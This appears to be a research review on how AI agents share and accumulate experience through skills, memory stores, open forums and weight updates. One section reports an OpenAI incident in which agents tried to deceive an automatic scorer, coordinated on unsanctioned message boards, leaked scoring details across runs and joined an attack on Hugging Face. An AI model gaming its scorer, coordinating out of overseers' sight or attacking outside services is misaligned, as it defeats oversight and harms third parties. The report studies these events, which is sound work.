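*SkillMentor* (2026) tested all pairings of eight models, with one model practising and the other using the resulting skills. Every model did better with another model's skills than with none. A stronger model often gained almost as much from a weaker model's skills as from its own, but a weaker model always gained less from a stronger model's skills than from its own. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes fewer mistakes while practising, so its skills leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

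*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that strong models fill in steps a skill leaves out and weak models don't. For example, if a skill includes the instruction "compute the average price", a strong model checks the units first, while a weak one computes the average immediately. Lan and colleagues compare a strong and a weak agent's steps on a task, find where they diverge, and add the missing steps to the skill. This significantly raised the weak agents' pass rates. It also helped the strong agent, which suggests that even a strong model sometimes skips steps it normally fills in.

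*MemCollab* (2026) also found that direct copying can fail. An agent with a 7-billion-parameter model did worse on a set of maths problems when it used lessons drawn only from a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts. When the lessons came from comparing both models' attempts, its score rose from 52.2% to 67.0%. Comparing attempts can filter out habits that suit only one of the models.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills developed from several models' work gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model. Weaker models were more useful sources than stronger ones. The paper also shows that changing the job can matter more than changing the model. A PDF-handling skill that agents had developed for one professional role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

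The benefit varies widely. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills from Qwen-3.5-4B, a very small model, raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score on a maths test from 33.0% to 67.5%, and skills from a larger Qwen model raised it to 73.9%. Some other transfers in the same experiments hurt performance. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which covers programming, memories from DeepSeek V3.2 raised GPT-5-mini's average score across three benchmarks only from 0.515 to 0.518, with a gain on one and slight drops on the other two. Agents' own memories worked best in that study, whereas in *WikiSkill* borrowed skills often beat the agent's own.

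The largest gains come from *MemRL* (2026), which had Gemini-3-pro go through the very hard questions of HLE ten times and then gave its memory to other models. With that memory, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. But *MemRL* explains that HLE questions have little in common, so the agent improves on them by memorising specific solutions. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from looking up answers rather than from getting better at hard questions.

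### Building on earlier generations

People learn what others have worked out, add to it and pass it on, so knowledge can accumulate beyond what one person could discover in a lifetime. To show that agents can do the same, an experiment has to find that a chain of agents beats a single agent, or separate agents, with the same total amount of experience, not just that scores rise along the chain.

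*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration that agents can benefit from other agents' experience. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, trained by reinforcement learning to solve simple memory and navigation problems. Each generation could both watch the previous one and explore on its own. Later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime.

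In one version of the demonstration, each generation was a new network that learned by changing its weights, so accumulation required training in every generation. In the other, the weights stayed fixed across generations, and the agents learned in context from what they observed. But their ability to learn from another agent still came from earlier training, which had to balance imitation with independent exploration so that agents would both use what earlier generations had learned and add to it.

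*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested accumulation using language models with frozen weights. Each agent is a harness that can rewrite its own code. In every round, the system picks two agents from an archive, favouring those that score well and solve unusual combinations of tasks. Both read a shared record of each agent's earlier code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the logs and results of that attempt. Each then changes its own code, and the two new versions join the archive.

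In the comparison run, agents also rewrote their own code, but each read only the record of its own lineage. Both runs produced about 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best agent from the sharing run solved 71.0% of them, compared with 56.7% for the best agent from the comparison run. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%.

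Both runs switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The switch probably explains part of the rise from the initial 20% on SWE-bench Verified, but it can't explain the difference between the runs.

The size of that difference is less certain, because the two agents seem to have faced different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and 71.0% is exactly 355 of them. No whole number out of 500 gives 56.7%, but 34 out of 60 does, and the two preliminary stages of the test have 60 tasks in total. The scores could also be averages over several runs, in which case the tasks may have been the same.

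The history of the code is better evidence that sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine new tools that improved the agents. The best agent in the sharing run had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent in the run without sharing had only five, because the other four appeared in separate lines that it couldn't learn from. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents with sharing and 9 without.

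The final harness's improvements over the original also held across several GPT and Claude models, probably because the useful changes concerned tools and the order of work rather than one model's quirks. This is closer to a lasting capability gain than a note about g2 is, though only in programming.

### How mistakes spread

When agents share a store, one false note can mislead all of them, and their mistakes can return to the store as new lessons.

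Let q be the share of wrong entries in a store, and suppose that an agent reads one random entry before each task. After a wrong entry it draws a wrong lesson 80% of the time, and after a right one 10% of the time. The share of wrong lessons among new ones is then

w = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q).

If agents save every lesson, the store drifts to the point where w = q, at which one third of its entries are wrong. Now add a filter that accepts a fraction f of wrong lessons and a fraction g of right ones. The share of wrong lessons among those it accepts is

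wf / (wf + (1 − w)g).

If the filter accepts 20% of wrong lessons (f = 0.2) and 90% of right ones (g = 0.9), the share of wrong entries in the store settles at about 3%. If it accepts both at the same rate, f and g cancel out and the share returns to one third.

Gao and Zhang's experiment with a contaminated pool is consistent with this. They started with a pool in which 75% of the pairs were badly biased, and the agents at first copied the flaws. As new pairs passed the filter and entered the pool, the agents recovered and performed almost as well as agents that had started with a clean pool. In the example above, a store that starts with 75% wrong entries would also recover, because only 27% of the first lessons to pass the filter would be wrong.

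But the bias was easy to detect. The scoring model gave half of the biased pairs close to 0 points and the other half about 50, but entry required 81. A mistake that looks plausible to the agent will often look plausible to another language model too, in which case f is not much smaller than g.

SkillsBench contains a mistake of this kind. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a three-dimensional scan. The agent that wrote the skill decided that the coordinates were in millimetres, called this a critical point, and built the conversion into a script. Two later sessions ran the script without questioning it, and both submitted a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the unit was at least debatable.

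Correct lessons can also hurt performance if they reach the wrong agent or task. After DeepSeek-Harness extended Codex's bank, Codex fell from 63.4% to 58.9% on ParseBench, where it had been the stronger of the two. Codex's lessons, by contrast, raised DeepSeek-Harness from 52.3% to 65.9%. Merging the experience of a strong and a weak agent can therefore make the strong one worse at the tasks where it had the advantage, even if the average over all tasks goes up.

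How the bank is organised also affects whether its lessons help. Zeng and colleagues stored lessons from the same questions in two ways, as a plain list and as a tree that grouped related lessons, summarised them and stated when they applied. On ParseBench, the agent scored 57.1% without memory, 52.2% with the list and 67.3% with the tree.

The best filter is a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a test suite, a customer's verdict or the original log of a session. When no such check exists, a system may count how many lessons support a rule, as EpiCon does among other things. But if ten agents read the same false note and each records a lesson based on it, the ten lessons amount to only one piece of evidence. To detect this, the harness would have to record which entries an agent had read before it wrote a new one.

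## What has happened when many deployed agents interacted freely?

When developers build a shared memory store, they decide what agents may save and how lessons are checked. Large numbers of agents have also exchanged messages without anyone planning what they should learn from one another. The best-documented cases are a laboratory game, a public website and a security test at OpenAI that went wrong.

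Agents in a group may converge (come to behave alike) or coordinate (fit their actions together) without any of them becoming able to do something new. Both changes are easy to mistake for greater capability.

### Agreeing on a name

A convention is an arbitrary habit that works because others share it, such as shaking hands. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents would develop one without a leader. The harness repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chooses one of ten letters as a "name" without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions, but no indication that it belongs to a population.

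All the agents in a population ran on the same frozen model, either one of three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the agents in each population came to use a single name, and with all but the oldest model this happened by about the 15th round. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200, and when they had 26 letters to choose from.

In a version with two names, Llama 3.1 agents kept their name 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. So a name that happens to be slightly more common succeeds more often and gains more users, until the other names disappear.

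Suppose the agents begin by choosing evenly among the ten letters. They match 10% of the time, so they average 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points per interaction. Once they all use the same letter, they average 100. Every agent could already produce that letter at the start, even though the rise would look like rapid learning on a chart. An agent that moved to a population using a different letter would lose points until it switched, so the gain is a local adaptation, though by a group rather than a single agent.

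Ashery and colleagues found that populations kept their convention indefinitely, even though no agent remembered more than five interactions. Each successful interaction put the same letter back into two agents' memories. If the harness wiped every memory at once, the agents would have to start again and might settle on another letter.

Interaction can also create a preference that the individual agents don't have. Choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half. In the third, they picked M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were exchanged. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but with the letters exchanged, it chose Q in only 45%. Further interactions amplified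 this small preference for M until most populations settled on it, which testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed.

The researchers also added agents that always used a rival name. The number needed to overturn an established convention depended on the model and the name. With Llama 3, a single agent in a population of 48, or 2%, could be enough. With Llama 2, it could take 67%. A minority that never switches can therefore change what a whole population does. But no name is better than another, so we can't tell from this game whether a population would adopt a better method if one member found it.

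### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, gave agents far more to learn from. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-like forum designed mainly for AI agents, which could post, comment and vote. By 2 February, the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Many of the agents ran in the OpenClaw harness, which prompts an agent to check the site every few hours. Since these agents can keep memories, a useful discovery by one could in principle have reached thousands of others.

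*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such influence in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days. It used an embedding model to measure how similar two posts were in meaning.

The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and checked whether the next group moved towards the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. The movement was about the same when they shuffled the scores at random, so the votes had no visible effect.

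Commenting had no visible effect either. After an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared its next 20 posts with its previous 20 and found that they had shifted no closer in meaning to that post than to random posts from the same day. Over their whole histories, agents changed little, and the most active changed least. Those that did change moved in different directions, so the agents weren't converging. The average content of the site settled within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before.

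Li, Li and Zhou looked for shared knowledge by posting 45 requests for recommendations of influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid references, which disagreed with one another. Agents may not have seen most of the requests, which weakens the evidence that they lacked shared knowledge. But the daily records of who replied to whom also contain no lasting leaders, because the few accounts that attracted the most attention changed from day to day.

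All of these tests examine what agents wrote on Moltbook. If an agent read a tip there about repairing a calendar tool and used it in its owner's work, its later posts might not have changed. To find out whether Moltbook made agents more capable, someone would have to give the same tasks to agents with and without access to it. The existing tests give no reason to believe in a gain, but they can't rule one out.

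It is also unclear how many of the accounts were acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimated this from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.2, and intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4.

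Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the study classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which it classes as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. The 15.3% figure is probably too low. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its expected score is √(1 − p), so an autonomous agent that posts half the time scores about 0.7 and counts as unclear. Under this model the expected score stays below 1 however rarely the agent posts, so skipped posts are less likely to explain the 54.8% figure. Technical faults, however, can also make an agent's timing irregular.

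*The Moltbook Illusion* cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and journalists who found that people could post directly as any agent. The study examined six episodes that had attracted wide attention, such as the agents' supposed religion, and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent.

Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in that study's data. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, the four busiest commenters wrote 28%, and the busiest one posted more than 166,000 comments in under two weeks. A script that comments at this rate probably isn't learning from what it comments on, so such accounts may partly explain the apparent lack of influence.

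Even among autonomous agents, similar behaviour would not prove that they had influenced each other, because agents that read the same suggestions or run on the same model may write similar things without reading each other's posts. Moltbook gave its agents a file suggesting what to post, and posts that followed it received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. Moltbook's agents also had little opportunity to develop ideas together, since 93.8% of comments replied to a post and not to another comment.

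### The message board at OpenAI

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, which had no common task, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI worked for days in July 2026 on a problem that many of them shared. OpenAI was evaluating these agents and had not deployed them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

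The most detailed account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

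OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the benchmark made an estimated 30–40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. On 8 July, one of them realised that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

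By 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents had also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators sorted the traffic as follows:

| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
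| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

About 75,000 further entries don't fit any category, and most of them are probably fragments of files.

The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that had started the board was running out of budget when a newer agent with the same task and far more budget introduced itself. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newer agent then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the newer agent.

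Other new conventions had a practical use. As the list of messages grew too long to read easily, one agent created its own mailbox, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers how to use its mailbox. Other agents eventually copied the practice. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

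This is clearly coordination, though it didn't always work. Agents could announce a plan and give others time to veto it, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others ignored requests to leave shared files alone.

### What did the sharing contribute?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest example is learning how the scorer works. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn from the scoring by itself. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended, which could ruin their own chances and benefit only the others. After many failures, one of these attempts revealed part of the command that starts the scorer.

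The board also let agents test explanations against more observations than any of them had alone. Some agents' working environments occasionally restarted, and an early theory was that they were short of memory. When other agents reported restarts without a shortage, the group dropped the theory. Another agent confidently predicted when the next restarts would come, and its peers soon found that the prediction was wrong.

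But the group never corrected its biggest mistake. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. Most thought this wasn't enough, because they had read the research paper on the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, and according to Wijk and colleagues, agents could have received a perfect score just by submitting the answers.

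Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. The board helped spread the belief that it did, since the first agent passed it on to its successor and others warned newcomers not to look at the answers. A lone agent that knew nothing about the supposed check might have submitted its answer and passed. So communication may have made some agents less successful at what they were trying to do. The group had not found a general way around the imagined check by 13 July, and the attack on Hugging Face produced little that helped.

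Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a way to communicate, so the size of any benefit from communicating is unknown. Much of what the group achieved could have come from the number of agents alone. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had only a 0.5% chance of making a discovery, at least one would almost certainly make it, so a discovery by someone on the board is no evidence that the board helped.

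Sharing matters more when a result requires several discoveries. If it takes two, and an agent has a 0.5% chance of making each, a lone agent has a 0.0025% chance of making both, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 3%. If every discovery reaches everyone, the group has a 99.5% chance of having both. A control run would need the same number of isolated agents with the same budgets, and would have to record which milestones at least one agent reached on its own. It could also include one agent with the whole group's budget, to separate the effect of sharing from that of more computation.

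The agents that never joined the board can't replace such a control. The agents that found the board often had impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to search more widely, so the two groups would have differed even without the messages.

There is also some doubt about how well the agents worked together. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. They also say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the group and how much distracted it.

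### What remained afterwards

The agents' discoveries lasted only as long as the board that stored them. In June, agents had used an earlier board in the same internal system, but OpenAI erased that board when replacing the software on 6 July. Two days later, the agent that started the main board had to discover for itself that messaging was possible.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents that had written on the main board stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The board remained, and after 13 July a later set of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. Information therefore persisted across agents, much as it does in a designed store. But the later agents were in the same surroundings, and there is no evidence that anything they read would have helped them with a different kind of task.

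The agents' willingness to cooperate may come from their training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If that training rewarded runs in which the messages helped, the habit of looking for other agents could now be in the weights, and erasing a board would not remove it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

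## What do weight updates add that context and memory do not?

If training can give agents lasting habits, developers could keep training a model on its agent's own work after deployment. To measure what the training adds, they would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with context alone, with weight updates alone and with both. Mirtaheri and colleagues did this and found that context produced most of the improvement. Weight updates raised success a little further and seemed to make the agent more careful.

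### The same tasks by both routes

The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and faced 109 tasks in four environments. It had to fix 22 bugs in the xarray library, carry out 21 jobs in a set of simulated apps, take 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and repair 44 faulty database queries. The researchers put each environment's tasks in five random orders. The agent's score for each task came from its first 16 separate attempts, and it could learn from them only after finishing all 16. One or two further rounds of 16 attempts gave it more experience but did not count towards the score.

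For the context route, the harness replayed up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts from earlier attempts. The best of four policies kept one successful transcript per task and stopped adding transcripts once the space was full.

The weight updates used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W.

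The researchers trained the adapter in two ways. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. Attempt i with reward r_i gets the *advantage*

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_k)/k,

and training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and rewards are 0 or 1, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that round.

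SDPO, a version of *self-distillation*, trains a model using a slowly updated copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher's context includes a hint, which is either a successful attempt at the same task or the feedback on a failed one. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities with it.

The average success rates, in percent, were:

| What the agent carried forward | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
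|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context, best policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Same context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

GRPO added 8.2 points on its own but only 2.2 on top of the best context policy, so the gains from weight updates and context largely overlap. The 2.2 points could be due to chance. The combination beat the context policy alone in four of the five task orders, but one order accounts for more than half of the average gain.

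GRPO helped most with the weakest context policy, which also kept failed attempts. It raised that policy's average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved all 20 combinations of environment and task order. With each of the other three policies, it added only 1.1 to 2.4 points. The best context policy reached 49.4% without any training, so choosing better transcripts achieved about as much as reinforcement learning.

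In this set-up, the agent made 32 graded attempts at each task with GRPO or context alone, and 48 with self-distillation. A deployed agent normally can't repeat an action such as sending a customer's payment 32 times to see which version works. The methods also used different amounts of computation, and the experiments covered only one model, without extended reasoning.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

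With transcripts in its context, the agent spent less time exploring. It read less of xarray's code, surveyed the laboratory less often and almost stopped looking up how to use the apps. This is desirable in an agent that has worked in a place before, but the agent also stopped checking things that were new in each task. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first.

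One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, the agent with transcripts found the three roommates, but requested $31.25 from each instead of $29.75 and submitted its work. In another attempt, an agent with transcripts that was also trained with GRPO calculated the share correctly and read the three requests back before submitting. Adding GRPO raised the number of successes from 10 to 16 out of 16 attempts. The share of attempts in which the agent inspected the result after its last change rose from 6% to 44%.

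GRPO can produce this change without anyone telling the agent to check. Suppose the agent checks in 8 of 16 attempts. Six of those 8 succeed, but only 2 of the other 8 do. The average reward is 0.5, so attempts with a check have an average advantage of 0.25 and the others have −0.25, and training makes checking more likely. Across the four environments, adding GRPO restored much of the checking while lookups stayed low.

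It is less clear that the extra checking caused the extra successes. In one database task, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded in 2. With self-distillation in place of GRPO, it never ran a query and succeeded in 6. An agent can use a query to confirm that a repair runs and still misunderstand what the user wanted. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the cause. Since their context policies only replayed transcripts, the experiment also doesn't show whether a written rule such as "test every repair before submitting it" would have worked as well as training.

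The researchers then tested the finished agents on tasks they had already seen, using the adapter and stored transcripts together and each alone. One version of the xarray agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the transcripts, so it retained some of what it had learned even without the transcripts. In the apps environment, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model, and most of the gain came from the transcripts.

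Neither route transferred reliably between environments. Transcripts from any of the other three environments improved software repair but made the agent worse at using the apps, and the adapters had mixed effects. These tests used agents from a single task order, so the results are preliminary. They suggest that updating an agent's weights by training on its work can also produce an adaptation specific to one environment.

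### A task on which weights won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite ranking. Their agent, running on Qwen3-8B, had to obey several rules in its instructions while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three messages per scenario and adapted them to what had failed. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, training while it worked. The results, in percent, were:

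| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback in context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Weights, PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Weights, REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| Weights, self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 |

PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods that, unlike GRPO, can learn from one attempt per scenario, which is closer to real deployment. The final scores include scenarios the agent had trained on, so the results on unseen groups are the better test of learning. The trained agents did clearly better on those groups too.

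Part of the explanation may be that the context approach was tested in a weak form. The harness gave the agent up to 20,000 tokens of feedback, which included the attackers' messages but not the agent's own earlier responses. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave their agent almost four times as much context, including whole successful transcripts.

The kind of lesson probably matters too. Every scenario taught roughly the same rule, that the agent's instructions take priority over whatever the user says. The agent had presumably seen this rule before and needed to apply it consistently under pressure. Training can strengthen that tendency, while another note about an old attack may not apply to the next one. By contrast, the agent needs to learn the meaning of g2 only once and can then read it from a note.

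The conflicting results for self-distillation are harder to explain. It was the best weight method for Fallah and colleagues but lowered the average for Mirtaheri and colleagues. One difference is how often the agents reused their experience. Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates, and final success fell from 75.2% to 45.3% when they allowed only one. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a single self-distillation step per round. The hints may also have differed in quality, because the feedback in the adversarial task stated the general lesson outright.

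### Knowing a fact in only one direction

A fact that a model learned in training can be less flexible than the same fact in a note. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed this with invented people. After training on sentences that gave a name and then a description, GPT-3 had 0% accuracy when asked to produce the name from the description. With the sentence in its context, accuracy was close to 100%.

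Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared finetuning and in-context learning using the same information. They invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that they couldn't already be in the training data of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They finetuned one copy on the facts and gave another copy the facts in its context. They then tested both on questions that required reversing a statement or combining two.

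The model usually generalised better from facts in context than from training on them. On a set of invented celebrities, it was nearly perfect with the facts in context and close to zero after ordinary training, because it kept choosing names that had been answers in training. The gap was smaller when the facts were connected. With invented names for 110 categories of animals and objects, training alone produced some correct reversals (inferring "B is A" from "A is B"), possibly because other facts led to the same conclusion. When the model was given only a new category's parent, it did poorly with either method.

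Training the database agent on "g2_reviews contains the electronics reviews" might therefore not be enough for it to answer a user who asks where to find electronics reviews. If the agent had that sentence in a note, it could probably answer both that question and the question of what g2_reviews contains.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a model read the training documents in context and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added these inferences to the training data. Training on the larger set closed the gap and, in many tests, did better than putting the documents in context. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the choice of training data rather than from storing knowledge in weights. However, generating the inferences takes extra computation, and a person or system has to guess which ones later questions will need.

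### Catastrophic forgetting

A note about one database doesn't change what the model knows about another, but a weight update can, because the same weights serve many tasks. A linear model with two weights shows how. Suppose it has learned w = (2,0), which correctly predicts 2 for the input (1,0). It now trains on a new example, (1,1) → 5. One gradient step of size 0.5 gives

w_new = (2,0) − 0.5 · (2 − 5) · (1,1) = (3.5, 1.5).

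The new prediction is right, since 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. But the prediction for the old input has gone from 2 to 3.5. The weights (2,3) would fit both examples, and the model could learn them by training on both together. This is why developers often mix old data into new training data.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of this kind. Transformer reports that researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it is worse in larger language models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier findings that range from a drop of about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to about 10%. It also cites evidence that training can make a model worse at identifying a task without erasing its ability to do it, in which case the right prompt might restore its performance.

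How much a model forgets when its weights are updated depends partly on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates given answers. Across Llama and Qwen models, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new task. The paper attributes this to the model training on its own outputs, which keeps it closer to what it already does. *RL's Razor* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when both methods reached the same performance on the new task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned science questions faster by imitation but lost more of its earlier abilities.

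Frozen weights don't protect everything an agent has learned, because a prompt or playbook can be overwritten too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained or prompted Qwen3-8B on three subjects in turn: using tools, financial questions and biology. It measures forgetting by

BWT = average over earlier subjects of (score at the end − score just after learning the subject).

A negative value means later learning did damage. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best version, improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Only a form of self-distillation that tied the model to its own earlier answers finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

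The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. The same form of self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved the score on changed facts by a modest 1.6 points on average, without lowering the score on unchanged ones. But it did badly when the model had to predict share prices from company reports, where right answers are often luck and so the reward is misleading.

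Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether the agents they improved with GRPO lost general abilities, so their results do not show how much worse the agents might have become at other tasks.

### Updating the weights for one task

In *test-time training*, the model trains briefly before answering, on the input itself, on similar examples or on worked examples in the prompt. Many versions then discard the update, which avoids lasting damage. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe this as the usual design and their own agents as an extension of it, because the adapter persists from task to task.

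A temporary weight update can't accumulate experience, because the reset that prevents damage also discards what the model learned. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method that reset after every input stayed close to the untrained model in all three subjects and on the company reports.

A compromise is to let only a small part of the system change. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design has a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Because this memory is stored in weights, the design doesn't fit neatly under either memory or weight updates.

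### What each route costs

| | Context and stored notes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The store can keep growing, but only what fits in the window has an effect | They take up no room in the window, but lessons share the same weights |
| Cost per use | The model processes the notes every time | Little or nothing extra after training |
| Speed | A note can help on the next task | The agent needs suitable examples and time to train |
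| Reversibility | Someone can delete a single note | Someone can remove a whole adapter, but not easily one lesson in it |
| Forgetting | The harness drops or overwrites notes | Training can damage unrelated abilities |

In the xarray environment, the agent's context was full after about four tasks when it kept failed attempts and never replaced old transcripts. Over the later tasks, the agent solved 39.2% with frozen weights and 43.5% with GRPO, which could keep learning from work that no longer fit in the context. Some of this difference may come from the early updates, so it doesn't prove that the later updates helped.

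Whether training saves money depends on how often the agent uses the lesson. Suppose notes add 20,000 tokens to every task and a training run costs as much as processing 100 million tokens. Training pays for itself after 5,000 tasks, provided the trained model does as well without the notes. A firm with ten such tasks a day would need more than a year to recover the cost, and its database might have changed by then.

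Training can be fast, at least for small models. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, an update took 5 to 10 seconds, while a scenario took 30 to 60 seconds. Training ran on a second graphics processor while the agent worked, so it added little delay. Scoring each attempt reliably may be a bigger problem than speed, because a program graded these scenarios and few real tasks have such a program.

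### Moving experience from notes into weights

An agent can use both routes in turn by learning something quickly in context and training it into the weights later. *Context distillation* does this directly. The teacher is the model with a note c in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the difference

D( p_teacher(answer | task, c), p_θ(answer | task) ),

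where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the database agent remembers to convert cents to dollars 95% of the time with the note and 30% without it. Successful training would bring the second figure close to 95%. It turns the temporary effect of a context into a lasting one. Mirtaheri and colleagues trace the method to 2022 work by Snell, Klein and Zhong.

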